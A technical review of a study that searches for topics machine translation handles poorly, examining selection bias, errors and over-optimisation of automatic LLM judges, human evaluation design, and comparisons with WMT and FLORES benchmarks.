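This costs much less than separating the two sets during the search. Nie and colleagues tested a method that takes two samples at every step, one to guide the search and one for the final estimate. It removes the bias, but with the same total number of samples, the mean squared error for epsilon-greedy was 23–35% higher than with ordinary averages. A topic search needs good estimates only for the ten topics it selects. Validating them with 25 new texts each takes 250 draws, less than 6% of a 4,500-draw search, and costs about $23 at the recalculated prices.

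The number of fresh texts needed for a margin of error $m$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within a topic and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With $\sigma = 10$, this gives:

| Margin of error | Texts needed to score one topic | Texts per topic to score the average of ten topics |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 16 | 2 |
| ±3 points | 43 | 5 |
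| ±2 points | 97 | 10 |
| ±1 point | 385 | 39 |

With 250 fresh texts, the margin of error is 1.2 points for the whole test set but 3.9 points for each topic. The topic margin is easily small enough to confirm that prisons and jails are harder than leasehold estates, but too large to rank most of the other topics.

Tasks with right-or-wrong scores need far more items. If a model fails half the questions in a domain, the standard deviation is 50 points, and it takes 385 questions to get a margin of ±5 points. Hu and Tang had this problem when they scored their first and latest instructions on 64 unused items. Using unused items removed the average bias in the measured improvement, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

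The evaluator also has to fix the list of topics before looking at the fresh scores. Dropping a topic because its new texts turned out easy and replacing it with the eleventh would bring back selection bias. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, build this rule into a protocol for comparing tuned prompts. They freeze a shortlist when tuning ends and evaluate it on items not used in tuning. They then repeatedly split those items, using one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to score the result.

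Xu and colleagues could do a similar check without any new translations, because they have scores for all 80,000 stored texts. They could run the search on 12 random texts from each topic, score the chosen topics on the other 13, and repeat this with many splits. The average gap between the chosen topics' scores on the two sets would show how much selection bias the search leaves.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) examined a different kind of selection. It chose problems that a model solved in 25% to 75% of eight attempts, then measured each problem again with 128 new attempts. The average solve rate rose only from 52.2% to 55.2%. The change was probably small because the problems came from the middle of the range, where lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. They don't cancel out this way in a list of the ten hardest topics, because nearly all the luck there makes topics look harder.

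Running the search several times and keeping only the topics that appear every time is a weaker check. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined a similar method for labelling training prompts as too hard for a model. Each of five runs flagged about 148 prompts, but many prompts appeared in only some of the runs, so the set flagged by every run kept shrinking as the researchers added more runs. Even a truly hard topic that each search finds 70% of the time would appear in all five independent searches only 17% of the time. And if all the searches draw on the same stored texts, a topic that looks hard only because of a lucky set of texts can appear every time.

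Fresh texts must also differ from the ones the search used. A second request for texts on leasehold estates may return the same definition copied on another site. The pipeline stores a source address with each text, so an evaluator can exclude pages the search has already used, but would have to compare the texts themselves to find copies on other sites. Some narrow topics may not have enough material left. For those, the evaluator could limit the search to ten draws per topic and keep the other 15 stored texts for the test. Ten such topics would supply 150 texts and give a margin of 1.6 points, but the search would choose its topics on weaker evidence.

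Retesting the topics on new texts removes only the effect of chance in which texts were sampled. If the automatic judge consistently marks good translations of legal terms as wrong, it will do the same on the new texts, and the topics will look just as hard again.

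## Whether the automatic judge measures real difficulty

A topic's score depends on how badly models translate its texts and how well the judge detects bad translations. A search for extreme scores therefore favours topics where the translations are poor and topics where the judge wrongly rates them as poor.

In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues admit that some topics may be outliers only because the judge's scores are noisy, but they then treat those scores as the truth.

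### How the judge's errors reach the top of the list

The formula for sampling luck also works for judge errors if they follow a bell curve and are independent of true difficulty. The standard deviation of the judge's average error on a topic, $b$, replaces the sampling error. If true difficulty has a standard deviation of 5 points across topics and $b = 3$, the ten topics rated hardest out of 3,200 appear about 17.5 points harder than average, and 4.6 of those points are judge error. With $b = 5$, judge error makes up half the difference. Drawing more texts doesn't reduce $b$.

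Rare but large errors do more damage. Suppose the judge scores 99% of topics perfectly, but in the other 1% it rejects a correct technical term, which adds 20 points to the difficulty. If topics have an average difficulty of 12 and a standard deviation of 5, the hardest correctly scored topic will be at about 30, while the tenth-highest of the 32 misjudged topics will be at about 34. The search would usually return ten misjudged topics, even though the judge would look excellent when tested on random topics.

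The same thing can happen in question answering. The question-writing prompt includes an example question about where the Great Barrier Reef is, with the answer "Coral Sea, off the coast of Queensland, Australia". If a model answers "Australia", the judge has to decide whether to accept it. Xu and colleagues tell the judge to check the source passage when a question has several valid answers, which should help, but a domain with many vague questions could still look hard.

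### Gemini as both judge and translator

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the translations and is also one of the three systems that produce them. If it scored its own translation of a text 10 points too high, the text's measured difficulty would fall by 3.3 points.

Gaps in Gemini's knowledge could matter more, because they affect the scores of all three systems. If Gemini has not learned a Ukrainian legal term, it may mistranslate the term and then accept the same mistake from Google Translate and Gemma. The topic would look easy, and the search would drop it. If Gemini strongly favors a wrong term, it may instead mark the other systems' correct translations as errors, and the topic would look hard.

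A judge from another company would reduce this problem. Rescoring the final 250 texts, with twelve translations each, would cost about $19 at the prices Xu and colleagues list for Gemini.

### Searching with a second metric

For the 2026 revision, Xu and colleagues ran the search with GEMBA (their prompt for Gemini), with MetricX (the trained regression model) and with both, and scored the resulting topics with each metric. Higher numbers mean harder topics:

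| Metric guiding the search | Final GEMBA difficulty | Final MetricX difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA | 23.6 | 12.7 |
| MetricX | 5.74 | 20.1 |
| Both | 18.0 | 15.3 |

The paper gives inconsistent starting values. The table's caption gives 8.03 for GEMBA and 3.56 for MetricX, but the text gives 8.03 for MetricX, which suggests someone swapped the two. The caption is probably right, because a GEMBA difficulty of 3.56 would make the starting topics about as easy as the easiest part of FLORES.

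The choice affects how to read the second row. Searching with MetricX lowers GEMBA difficulty by 2.3 points according to the caption's figures, or raises it by 2.2 points if the values are swapped. Either way, MetricX difficulty rises by at least 12 points while GEMBA difficulty changes little.

The GEMBA search provides the paper's best evidence that the topics it finds are hard. The search didn't use MetricX to choose them, yet MetricX scores them as harder than the starting topics, by 9.1 points according to the caption or 4.7 according to the text. But the two metrics aren't fully independent. Google makes both, and the 2025 version of MetricX is a fine-tuned Gemma 3, so they may share some errors.

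A search can go badly wrong even with a widely used metric, as the MetricX search did. If both metrics' topic scores followed bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$, searching with either metric would raise the other by the same fraction, $\rho$, of what a direct search would achieve. On the caption's figures, however, the GEMBA search achieves 55% of the possible rise in MetricX difficulty, while the MetricX search lowers GEMBA difficulty.

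A likely explanation is that MetricX gives extreme scores to a small group of topics in which GEMBA detects few errors. MetricX was trained on ratings of competition translations, and short web extracts may be too different from those. But GEMBA could also be missing real errors. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a few bilingual readers could find out by checking translations from the topics selected using MetricX.

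### Averaging metrics and stopping early

One of the two remedies Xu and colleagues suggest is to guide the search by an average of metrics that work differently, so that a topic has to rate as hard on all of them. If two judges each have an error of $b = 5$ and their errors are independent, averaging their scores reduces error's share of a selected topic's lead from 50% to 33%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share falls only to 43%.

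The combined search avoided the failure of the MetricX search, and both difficulties rose well above their starting values. But its two final scores average 16.65, below the 18.15 for the search with GEMBA alone. A search that maximised the plain average should have preferred the topics found with GEMBA alone. Perhaps Xu and colleagues rescaled the metrics before averaging, or the search missed some good topics. Averaging also gives a poor metric as much influence as a good one, so it can make the results worse.

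The other remedy is to search with one metric, monitor another, and end the search when the second stops rising. GEMBA difficulty barely rose or even fell during the MetricX search, so this check would probably have stopped it early and seems useful as a warning.

The second metric is less useful for deciding when to stop a search, because it also levels off when the search has succeeded in finding nearly all the hard topics. Stopping early also leaves many topics untried. It would be better to complete the search, score the top 50 or so topics with the second metric, and inspect those on which the two metrics disagree.

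### What kinds of errors the judge finds

Xu and colleagues also analysed the errors in translations of 250 texts that the search found. They used AutoMQM, which prompts a language model to list and classify the errors in a translation. The categories come from MQM, a scheme that professional translators use to mark errors.

Of the errors listed, 47.7% concerned terminology, 42.3% accuracy, 5.1% style and 4.9% fluency. Nearly all the terminology errors were terms that didn't fit the context. By severity, 8.0% were critical, 70.7% major and 21.3% minor.

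These figures fit the idea that specialised meanings of ordinary words cause much of the difficulty. But they are shares of errors, so they don't show how many of the 250 texts contain one. The figures also aren't compared with those for random texts, where terminology might be just as common a problem.

Xu and colleagues describe major errors as changing the meaning, but their prompt defines them as errors that disrupt the flow while leaving the message understandable. Under the prompt's definitions, only the 8.0% of errors marked critical prevent a reader from understanding the text.

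The analysis is only weak evidence that the judge is right. Like the judge, AutoMQM is a language model prompted with the source and the translation. If a model treats a correct legal term as wrong, it may give the translation a low score under one prompt and list a terminology error under the other.

Language models are also unreliable at locating errors. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that several MQM-style judges marked error spans with only 10–21% precision, and 3–12% for major errors. Newer models may do better, but people still need to check percentages from such a tool.

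A list of errors makes that check easier because it points to particular words. Some of the published examples are clearly real errors, such as the Chinese translation that turned the legal term "battery" into an electric battery. A Czech translation of a text on hearsay called hearsay a "literal" statement and used a non-existent word for "out-of-court". The judge gave the Czech translation 25 out of 100, which seems fair.

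Other examples are less clear. The German translation that supposedly swapped jails and prisons used *Gefängnisse* for "jails" and *Haftanstalten* for "prisons". These words are near-synonyms, so a German reader might find the distinction blurred rather than reversed.

Correcting legal translations is hard for people too. Xu and colleagues rightly reject the German word for deportation as a translation of "removal", but their own suggestion, *Überweisung*, usually means a bank transfer or a medical referral. German courts call the transfer of a case *Verweisung*.

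### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

The 2025 WMT competition shows how much automatic scores can differ from human ones when someone optimises for them. The organisers first ranked the systems with five automatic scorers: two GEMBA-style judges, MetricX and two other trained metrics. For the two languages with the fewest resources, they used a simpler comparison with human translations.

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. These results from Kocmi and colleagues show that human raters often disagreed. A range means the ratings couldn't reliably separate the systems in those places.

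| Translation from English into | Automatic rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 | 1–3 |
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 |
| Ukrainian | 1 | 4–5 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 |

For Egyptian Arabic, human raters gave the system 3.2 points out of 100, while GPT-4.1 got 77.0. The organisers say systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead, which quality estimators would probably overlook.

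The organisers suspect that Shy-hunyuan-MT got such high automatic scores because its developers had trained it to score well on XCOMET, one of the trained metrics, and on a GEMBA prompt. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps improving after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had already warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations.

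This result also suggests that averaging scores does not fully solve the problem. The ranking combined five scorers of three types, and its GEMBA judges ran on different models from the one used in training. The system still came first, so the scorers probably shared some of the weaknesses that training had exploited.

Cohere had a milder version of the problem with its 2026 translation model. Kocmi and colleagues report that training with a language-model judge as the reward improved some scores but made translations worse in a few low-resource languages. They attribute the decline to the judge's weakness in those languages and added another round of training to correct it.

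A topic search should be less vulnerable than training to errors in the automatic score, because training can change a model's wording in any way that raises the score, while a search can only choose among existing topics. The WMT result shows that these errors can be exploited, but they would probably distort a search less than that result suggests.

For its 2026 competition, WMT planned to have people evaluate all submitted systems except obvious outliers, instead of using automatic scores to drop the weaker ones.

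### How well language-model judges agree with people

Judges are much better at comparing systems than at comparing single translations. In the survey's results for MQM-style judges, accuracy was 83–88% for systems but only about 51–55% for single segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) similarly reports that large language models ranked systems well, but that metrics with access to a human translation did better on single segments. A topic search can't use those metrics because it has no human translations.

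Language models did better in Cohere's own test. On 24,000 translated segments with human ratings, a GEMBA-style prompt with GPT-5.4 had a pairwise accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 44.9% for XCOMET. Scoring fluency and adequacy separately raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 51.0%, but its rankings still differed from the human ones for about half the pairs.

Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed well with human judgments of whole systems and beat traditional neural metrics, so strong results at this level don't necessarily require a large model.

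A topic's score lies between these two levels. It averages up to 300 translations (25 texts with twelve translations each), so random errors on single translations largely cancel out. But the texts concern the same subject and often contain the same terms. If the judge is wrong about one of those terms, its errors will all shift the score in the same direction, and averaging won't remove them. Good results for whole systems, whose test sets cover many subjects, may therefore not hold for narrow topics.

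*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) found more encouraging results when it tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge without reference translations. The judge's correlation with native speakers' ratings was at least 0.73 in all five languages, including Ukrainian, and above 0.86 in French and Indonesian. The correlation between two human raters under the same scoring protocol is usually about 0.48. If the judge's correlation were also 0.73 for topics, and scores followed bell curves, the topics it chose would be 73% as far from the average in human ratings as the topics people would have chosen.

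The mean score of several automatic judges also agrees well with human scores. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, the mean score of three judges correlated at 0.78 with the mean score of three people. Agreement was about as good for low-resource languages as for others.

However, adding more judges of the same kind might help little. The three judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.83 with one another, compared with about 0.71 among the people. If random disagreement were the only problem, the judges' mean score and the people's mean score should have a correlation of about 0.91. The actual correlation is lower, which suggests that the judges share errors, or at least preferences, that the people don't.

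Law may be especially difficult for automatic judges. In one test in the survey, an automatic judge's overall scores for legal headnotes, which are short summaries of court decisions, correlated at only 0.26 with human ratings. That test covered summaries rather than translations, but all five of the hardest topics that Xu and colleagues list are about law.

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on who provides the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) separates a judge's reliability, or consistency, from its validity, and finds that more capable judges don't close the gap between different groups of raters. It cites a precedent in translation, where expert and crowd ratings ranked systems very differently, and some automatic metrics matched the expert ratings more closely than the crowd ratings did.

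*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree in their evaluations of text about software, combining their ratings into one label often makes language-model judges appear to match or surpass people.

### The missing human evaluation

Xu and colleagues report no human ratings of the texts their search found. Their examples show that some of the errors are real, but not how often the judge is right across the ten topics, which a fairly small study could measure.

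The study would need 25 new texts from each of the ten topics and, for comparison, 250 texts of similar length from random topics. The same three systems would translate all 500 texts into the four languages, which gives 6,000 translations. Raters would see the two groups mixed, without knowing which group each text came from, because they might otherwise look harder for errors in the supposedly difficult texts.

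Human raters could use Error Span Annotation, the main protocol at WMT25. They mark each error as minor or major and then score the translation from 0 to 100. Subtracting the average score from 100 gives a human difficulty score on the same scale as the judge's.

The main result would be the difference in difficulty between the found texts and the random ones. Suppose the judge gives the found texts a difficulty of 24 and the random ones 8, while people give them 18 and 10. The human gap would then be 8 points, half the judge's gap of 16. With 250 texts in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points between texts, the human gap would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points, which is precise enough to show whether the search finds harder texts. With 25 texts per topic, however, only large judge errors on a single topic would be detectable.

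The raters should be professional translators, and those rating the legal texts should know both legal systems. At least two people should rate each translation, and the researchers should keep the ratings separate. At WMT25, the correlation between raters was 0.64 for English–Ukrainian but only 0.23 for English–Chinese, so a single rater's score can be unreliable.

WMT25 raters took between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds per source word in the most comparable language pairs. At those speeds, rating 6,000 translations of 30-word texts once would take about 48 hours, and rating them twice would take about 95. Legal texts would probably take longer, because raters would have to look up terms. A group with less money could start with one language and one system, which would need 500 translations and about eight hours for two ratings each.

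## How hard WMT and FLORES still are, and how the searched topics compare

The ten hardest topics have an average difficulty of 24.56. That number is hard to interpret without the same judge's scores on other test sets, and FLORES and WMT are the obvious ones to compare. These two differ a lot in how hard they still are, partly because their makers collect texts in very different ways.

### A set from 2021 and a new set every year

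According to its domain labels, the 3,001 sentences in FLORES-101 come from several Wikimedia sites, including the news site Wikinews and the travel guide Wikivoyage. FLORES-200 followed in 2022 and covers 204 languages. Its most widely used part, devtest, has 1,012 sentences.

Every language version of FLORES contains the same sentences, so an evaluator can test any of more than 41,000 translation directions. But the sentences have been public for years, long enough to end up in training data, and nobody picked them for difficulty.

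WMT's yearly sets use only texts that people originally wrote in the source language, and professional agencies provide the reference translations. In the report on the 2025 edition, Kocmi and colleagues describe the English part like this:

| Domain | Source | Documents | Segments | Words per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Opinion pieces from February 2025 | 14 | 94 | 95 |
| Social | Threads on Mastodon, a social network | 9 | 91 | 98 |
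| Speech | Automatic transcripts of YouTube clips | 62 | 62 | 145 |
| Literary | Two chapters of an amateur story | 2 | 85 | 117 |
| Dialogue | Users asking an agent for hotels and restaurants | 26 | 52 | 179 |

A segment is one or more paragraphs, and each domain has only about 9,000 words. The news domain in WMT25 consists of 14 opinion pieces, and the literary domain is a single story, so a domain's average depends as much on those few documents as on the kind of writing.

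### How WMT25 picked harder documents

For news, social media and speech, the organisers had more material than they needed, so they selected documents by predicted difficulty. They scored each paragraph with Sentinel-src-25, a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it, and averaged the scores over each document. They kept the documents with the worst predicted quality, then read through them to remove garbled texts.

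For the speech domain, for example, the organisers collected about 2,700 videos per language and cut a clip of 30 to 50 seconds from each. They discarded 90% of the clips in the sampling step, then removed about two thirds of the rest by hand.

The organisers also made the English news harder by collecting only opinion pieces, because columnists tend to write in a more complex style than reporters. The literary and dialogue domains had too few texts to select by difficulty.

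This method also searches for hard texts, but without translating them. Whether it works depends on how well a model can predict difficulty from the source text alone.

### Predicting difficulty from the source text

In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) trained the predictor on human ratings from past WMT competitions. They started from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and added a small network that outputs one number. The training data pairs each source text with the score a rater gave one of its translations, but leaves out the translation itself.

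Suppose four systems translated a text and got scores of 95, 90, 60 and 85. The training data then contains the same text four times, each with a different target. Training penalises the squared error, so the model's best prediction is the average, 82.5. It therefore learns to estimate the average quality of several systems' translations, which is the same kind of quantity that a topic search measures.

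Training first uses a large collection of overall quality scores, then ratings from professionals who marked individual errors. The two stages together take about four hours on a single consumer graphics card.

To test such predictors, Proietti and colleagues ask whether they put texts in the right order for a given system. For each system $m$ and target language $l$, they compare the predicted scores $\hat D_{m,l}$ with the human scores $D_{m,l}$ using Kendall's $\tau_b$, a rank correlation, and then average:

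$$\text{DEC} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\frac{1}{|M_l|}\sum_{m \in M_l}\tau_b\left(\hat D_{m,l},\, D_{m,l}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the set of target languages and $M_l$ is the set of systems that translate into language $l$. If there are no ties, $\tau_b$ is the share of text pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means an ordering no better than chance.

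They ran the test on WMT24, with 634 English source texts and human scores for 11 to 16 translations of each. The version of the predictor they used, Sentinel-src-24, was trained without any WMT24 data.

| Method | DEC |
|---|---|
| Average of the true human scores for the text | 0.224 |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 |
| Translate with four other models, score with XCOMET | 0.177 |
| Text length | 0.121 |
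| Ask Command A, naming the target language | 0.104 |
| Ask GPT-4o, naming the target language | 0.080 |
| Height of the grammatical tree | 0.080 |
| Rarity of the words | −0.040 |

Sentinel's score of 0.182 means that, ignoring ties, it orders about 59% of text pairs correctly. This is about four fifths of the ceiling of 0.224, or about 61% of pairs, which is the score obtained by using the average of the true human scores. The ceiling is low because a text that is hard for one system in one language is often easy for another system, and because human ratings are noisy.

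General-purpose language models were poor at judging how hard a text would be to translate, worse than a word count, and rare words didn't predict difficulty at all. A topic search that relied on a chatbot's judgment or on obscure vocabulary would therefore do little better at finding hard texts than picking at random.

Proietti and colleagues also checked whether people and machines struggle with the same texts. The correlations between pairs of translation models ranged from 0.151 to 0.221, while those between a model and a human translator ranged from 0.109 to 0.137. Because all of these correlations are low, they give only modest support to Xu and colleagues' idea that human intuition is a poor guide to what models find hard.

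The predictor's clear weakness is that its scores follow text length too closely. Predicted difficulty has a correlation of 0.66 with length, compared with 0.22 for difficulty according to human scores. The WMT25 organisers averaged the predictions over paragraphs, which stops a document from looking hard just because it has many paragraphs, but documents with long paragraphs would still have tended to look harder.

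### Did the selection make WMT25 harder?

WMT probably got harder between 2024 and 2025. In WMT24, human raters almost always gave the best system for each language between 90 and 100 points. In WMT25, the best system often scored below 90, although for most segments at least one system still scored at least 90.

The difficulty scores from Xu and colleagues allow a rough check, because the same judge scored both years. Between 2024 and 2025, speech rose from 8.3 to 17.3, news from 6.4 to 14.3 and social media from 10.1 to 11.8. Literary texts, which the organisers didn't select by difficulty, rose from 8.3 to 9.9. The three domains selected by difficulty rose by 6.2 points on average, compared with 1.6 for literary texts.

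This isn't a clean experiment, because texts became longer in all four domains and news switched to opinion pieces. But length can't be the main reason for the increase in difficulty, because literary texts became three times as long and social texts six times as long, and neither got much harder.

### How close strong systems are on FLORES

In *HardMTBench*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 22 translation systems on Chinese and English. On FLORES-200 from Chinese to English, the scores ran from 87.26 to 95.13, a range of 7.87 points. That range is narrow for such different systems, which included a translation model with 1.8 billion parameters and some of the largest commercial models of the time.

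(In this direction, the Chinese text is itself a translation of the English original, which WMT's rule about source texts is meant to prevent. It doesn't seem to explain the narrow range, since the range from English to Chinese was 8.37 points.)

HardMTBench is their alternative. They began with 108,554 pairs of Chinese and English texts and filtered them down to about 84,600. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated each pair from 0 to 100 for the specialised knowledge it requires ($D$), for how hard it is to translate ($F$) and for whether the existing translation is correct. Gemini also listed the technical terms, which gave a score for how densely they occur ($T$). After removing pairs with doubtful translations, Li and colleagues ranked the rest by

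$$H = 0.4\,D + 0.4\,F + 0.2\,T$$

and kept the top 833 or 834 in each of 12 domains, 10,000 pairs in all. As with WMT25's selection, no system had to translate anything first.

The next table gives the results for all three benchmarks. The judge was an open-weight OpenAI model with a GEMBA prompt. Average difficulty is 100 minus the mean score it gave the 22 systems.

| Test set | Average difficulty | Range between systems |
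|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200, Chinese to English | 7.3 | 7.87 |
| HardMTBench, Chinese to English | 13.3 | 15.74 |
| FLORES-200, English to Chinese | 7.0 | 8.37 |
| HardMTBench, English to Chinese | 12.1 | 14.37 |
| WMT25, English to Chinese | 12.8 | 16.18 |

HardMTBench, a new benchmark of 10,000 specialised texts, is nearly twice as hard as FLORES and spreads the systems' scores nearly twice as far apart. WMT25, an ordinary edition of WMT with difficulty sampling, is about as hard as HardMTBench and separates the systems just as well in the one translation direction where all three can be compared.

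The wider range of scores on HardMTBench also comes mostly from the weaker systems. From Chinese to English, the ten best systems lie within 1.3 points of each other on FLORES and within 1.8 on HardMTBench, while the weakest system drops from 87.3 to 75.7. HardMTBench is therefore much more useful for testing whether a small model can replace a large one, but it adds little when choosing among the leading models.

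The rankings changed somewhat between FLORES and HardMTBench, with a rank correlation of 0.88 averaged over both directions. The correlation between WMT25 and HardMTBench was 0.78 from English to Chinese. Most changes were in the middle and lower ranks. Gemma 4 31B, for example, fell from fourth on FLORES to sixth on HardMTBench, a small change given that the systems around it are fractions of a point apart.

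### Major errors in WMT24 and WMT26

Average scores can hide how often a system makes a serious mistake, but human raters can count those mistakes. In the September 2026 report on Cohere's translation model, Kocmi and colleagues had people mark the errors that one strong system made on WMT24 and WMT26. They don't name the system, but place it between two of Cohere's models. The table gives the share of segments with at least one major error, starting with the language where that share rose most.

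| Target language | Change in points | WMT24 | WMT26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican Spanish | +20.7 | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| Arabic | +15.2 | 19.7% | 34.9% |
| Japanese | +14.3 | 14.6% | 28.9% |
| German | +14.2 | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | +10.9 | 6.6% | 17.5% |
| French | +6.3 | 7.6% | 13.9% |
| Simplified Chinese | +3.7 | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Italian | −0.4 | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Korean | −10.6 | 29.9% | 19.3% |
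| Average | +8.2 | 15.8% | 24.0% |

WMT26 is harder in seven of the nine languages, equally hard in Italian and clearly easier in Korean. The two evaluations took place in different months with partly different raters. A stricter or more lenient group of raters could easily explain the Korean result, and could also explain part of the increase in difficulty elsewhere.

Extra instructions, as well as harder texts, may have contributed to the additional errors in 2026. According to the task description from WMT (2026), each sample would come with instructions, such as a glossary to follow or a request for formal language, and ignoring one would count as a translation error. If raters applied that rule here, some of the additional errors are failures to follow instructions.

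Kocmi and colleagues' description of WMT24 as "nearly solved" for these languages seems too strong, since a good system still makes a major error in about one segment in six. The description fits Portuguese and French much better than Korean or German. The more practical problem is that about five segments in six no longer reveal a major error, so an evaluator pays for many ratings that show very little.

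WMT26 leaves translation systems plenty of room for improvement, at least according to an automatic judge. In Cohere's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 15 systems scores ranging from 61.9 to 84.4. The difficulty of WMT26, which is 100 minus the score, was therefore nearly 16 even for the best system.

### The searched topics against whole domains

Xu and colleagues scored 13 domains from WMT24, WMT25 and FLORES-101 with the judge and the three translation systems from their search. They give two figures for each domain, one for all its texts and one for the 25 hardest:

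| Domain | Words per text | Difficulty, all texts | Difficulty, 25 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24 social | 16 | 10.1 | 39.9 |
| WMT24 literary | 38 | 8.3 | 19.0 |
| WMT24 speech | 73 | 8.3 | 16.1 |
| WMT24 news | 54 | 6.4 | 14.1 |
| WMT25 speech | 145 | 17.3 | 25.6 |
| WMT25 news | 95 | 14.3 | 23.9 |
| WMT25 social | 98 | 11.8 | 18.9 |
| WMT25 literary | 117 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| WMT25 dialogue | 179 | 5.7 | 9.1 |
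| FLORES disasters | 18 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| FLORES travel | 21 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| FLORES politics | 21 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| FLORES sports | 18 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

The five hardest topics from the search have difficulty scores of 21.0 to 39.5, all higher than the hardest whole domain, WMT25 speech, at 17.3. The lowest of the five scores is more than four times that of any FLORES domain.

The WMT25 figures look believable because human raters agreed with most of the difficulty order. For the three target languages in both the human evaluation and the search (Czech, Ukrainian and Chinese), subtracting the best system's average human score from 100 gives a difficulty of 13.8 for speech, 10.4 for news, 10.3 for social media and 3.5 for literary texts. These numbers are lower than the judge's because they cover only the best system in each language.

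The comparison is uneven, though, because the searched topics are the extremes of a list of 3,200, while the figures for WMT and FLORES are averages over whole domains. WMT has four or five domains a year, which its organisers chose for variety and because people without specialist knowledge can rate them.

Before the search, the average difficulty of all the topics was about 8.0, by the more plausible reading of the paper's figures. This is in the middle of the range for the WMT24 domains and below every WMT25 domain except dialogue. If topics vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5, as in the earlier examples, the hardest of 13 randomly chosen topics would score about 16, close to the 17.3 of WMT25 speech, the hardest benchmark domain. About 3% of the topics, or 100 of the 3,200, would be harder than WMT25 speech.

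An average web extract is about as hard to translate as an average WMT24 text and somewhat harder than a FLORES sentence. The five topics are harder than either benchmark because the search could choose them from thousands.

### The 25 hardest texts in each domain

The last column of the table uses only the hardest texts from each benchmark, which makes the comparison with the searched topics more even, and WMT does much better. The 25 hardest social posts from WMT24 score 39.9, level with prisons and jails. The hardest texts from WMT25 speech and WMT25 news score 25.6 and 23.9, above the fourth and fifth topics at 21.2 and 21.0. Xu and colleagues correctly say that all five topics are harder than most of these subsets, but only a few topics still lead WMT.

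The 25 hardest texts make up a larger share of some domains than others. The paper calls the texts "sentences", but those from WMT25 average up to 191 words, so they must be whole segments. WMT25 speech has only 62 segments, so the hardest 25 are 40% of the domain, and for dialogue they are almost half. WMT24's social posts average 16 words and probably number in the hundreds, so the hardest 25 are a much smaller and more extreme share. This may be most of the reason their difficulty jumps from 10.1 to 39.9.

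This affects the FLORES figures most. Choosing the 25 hardest politics sentences raises the difficulty only from 3.8 to 3.9, so there can't have been many more than 25 to choose from, unless they are all almost equally hard. The same is true of disasters and sports. The low figures in the last column therefore don't prove that FLORES has no hard sentences. A fairer test would take the hardest 25 from all 1,012 sentences in devtest, which would certainly give a higher number. It would still be hard to match the searched topics, though, because the FLORES domain averages are all below 5.

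Taking only the hardest benchmark texts also makes the benchmarks look harder relative to the searched topics, because each topic's figure is an average over all its texts, including the easy ones. The hardest 25 of the ten topics' 250 texts would average roughly 45, assuming a standard deviation of 10 within each topic.

The benchmark subsets are also more exposed to selection bias, because their texts were picked individually for their scores, while random variation in the scores of single texts partly cancels out in a topic's average. Scoring the texts again would probably lower the 39.9 for social posts by more than the 39.5 for prisons and jails.

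Test set size matters more than any of this. Twenty-five texts are enough for a table, but a searched test set would have around 250. Xu and colleagues' word counts for WMT25 match the organisers' statistics, so they probably scored every English segment. Those 384 segments have an average difficulty of about 12. Even if 134 of them had a difficulty of zero, the most favourable case, the other 250 would average only 18.5. So no 250 segments from WMT25 can reach the 24.56 of the ten searched topics.

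WMT contains texts as hard as almost anything the search found, but only a few dozen of them, and they share no subject that would help an evaluator find more. A topic label such as "leasehold estates" works as a query, so an evaluator can use it to find another 25 texts that are probably about as hard. This ability to find more hard texts is a better argument for the search than a comparison of the hardest examples.

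### How much length matters

Xu and colleagues stress that their topics are harder even though the texts are shorter. This is a fair point against WMT25, whose segments average 95 to 179 words, compared with 29 to 34 for the searched texts. The longer segments should make WMT25 harder, but it is still easier than the searched topics.

The searched texts are about 60% longer than FLORES sentences, which favours the topics in this comparison, but length explains little of the gap. Even if difficulty grew in direct proportion to length, which is probably an overestimate, the hardest FLORES domain would rise from 4.7 at 18 words to about 8 at 30 words, still far below 21.

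The social posts from WMT24 don't fit the claim. The 25 hardest are just as difficult as the texts on prisons and jails, but they average 22 words rather than 29.

Across domains, length is a poor guide to difficulty. The shortest WMT24 texts are the hardest of that year, and the longest WMT25 texts, the dialogues about hotels, are the easiest. A request for free parking in Cambridge is still easy to translate when it runs to 179 words. Social posts are short but full of slang and unexplained references, and a transcript of someone talking about Netflix includes speech recognition errors.

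Length changes what a score means. In a 30-word definition, the term being defined is usually the point of the whole text, so one wrong word can ruin the translation. The same mistake in a 145-word segment might lower the score by only a few points. A short text that isolates a hard term will therefore tend to get a more extreme score than a long text containing the same term, which may explain part of the topics' high difficulty.

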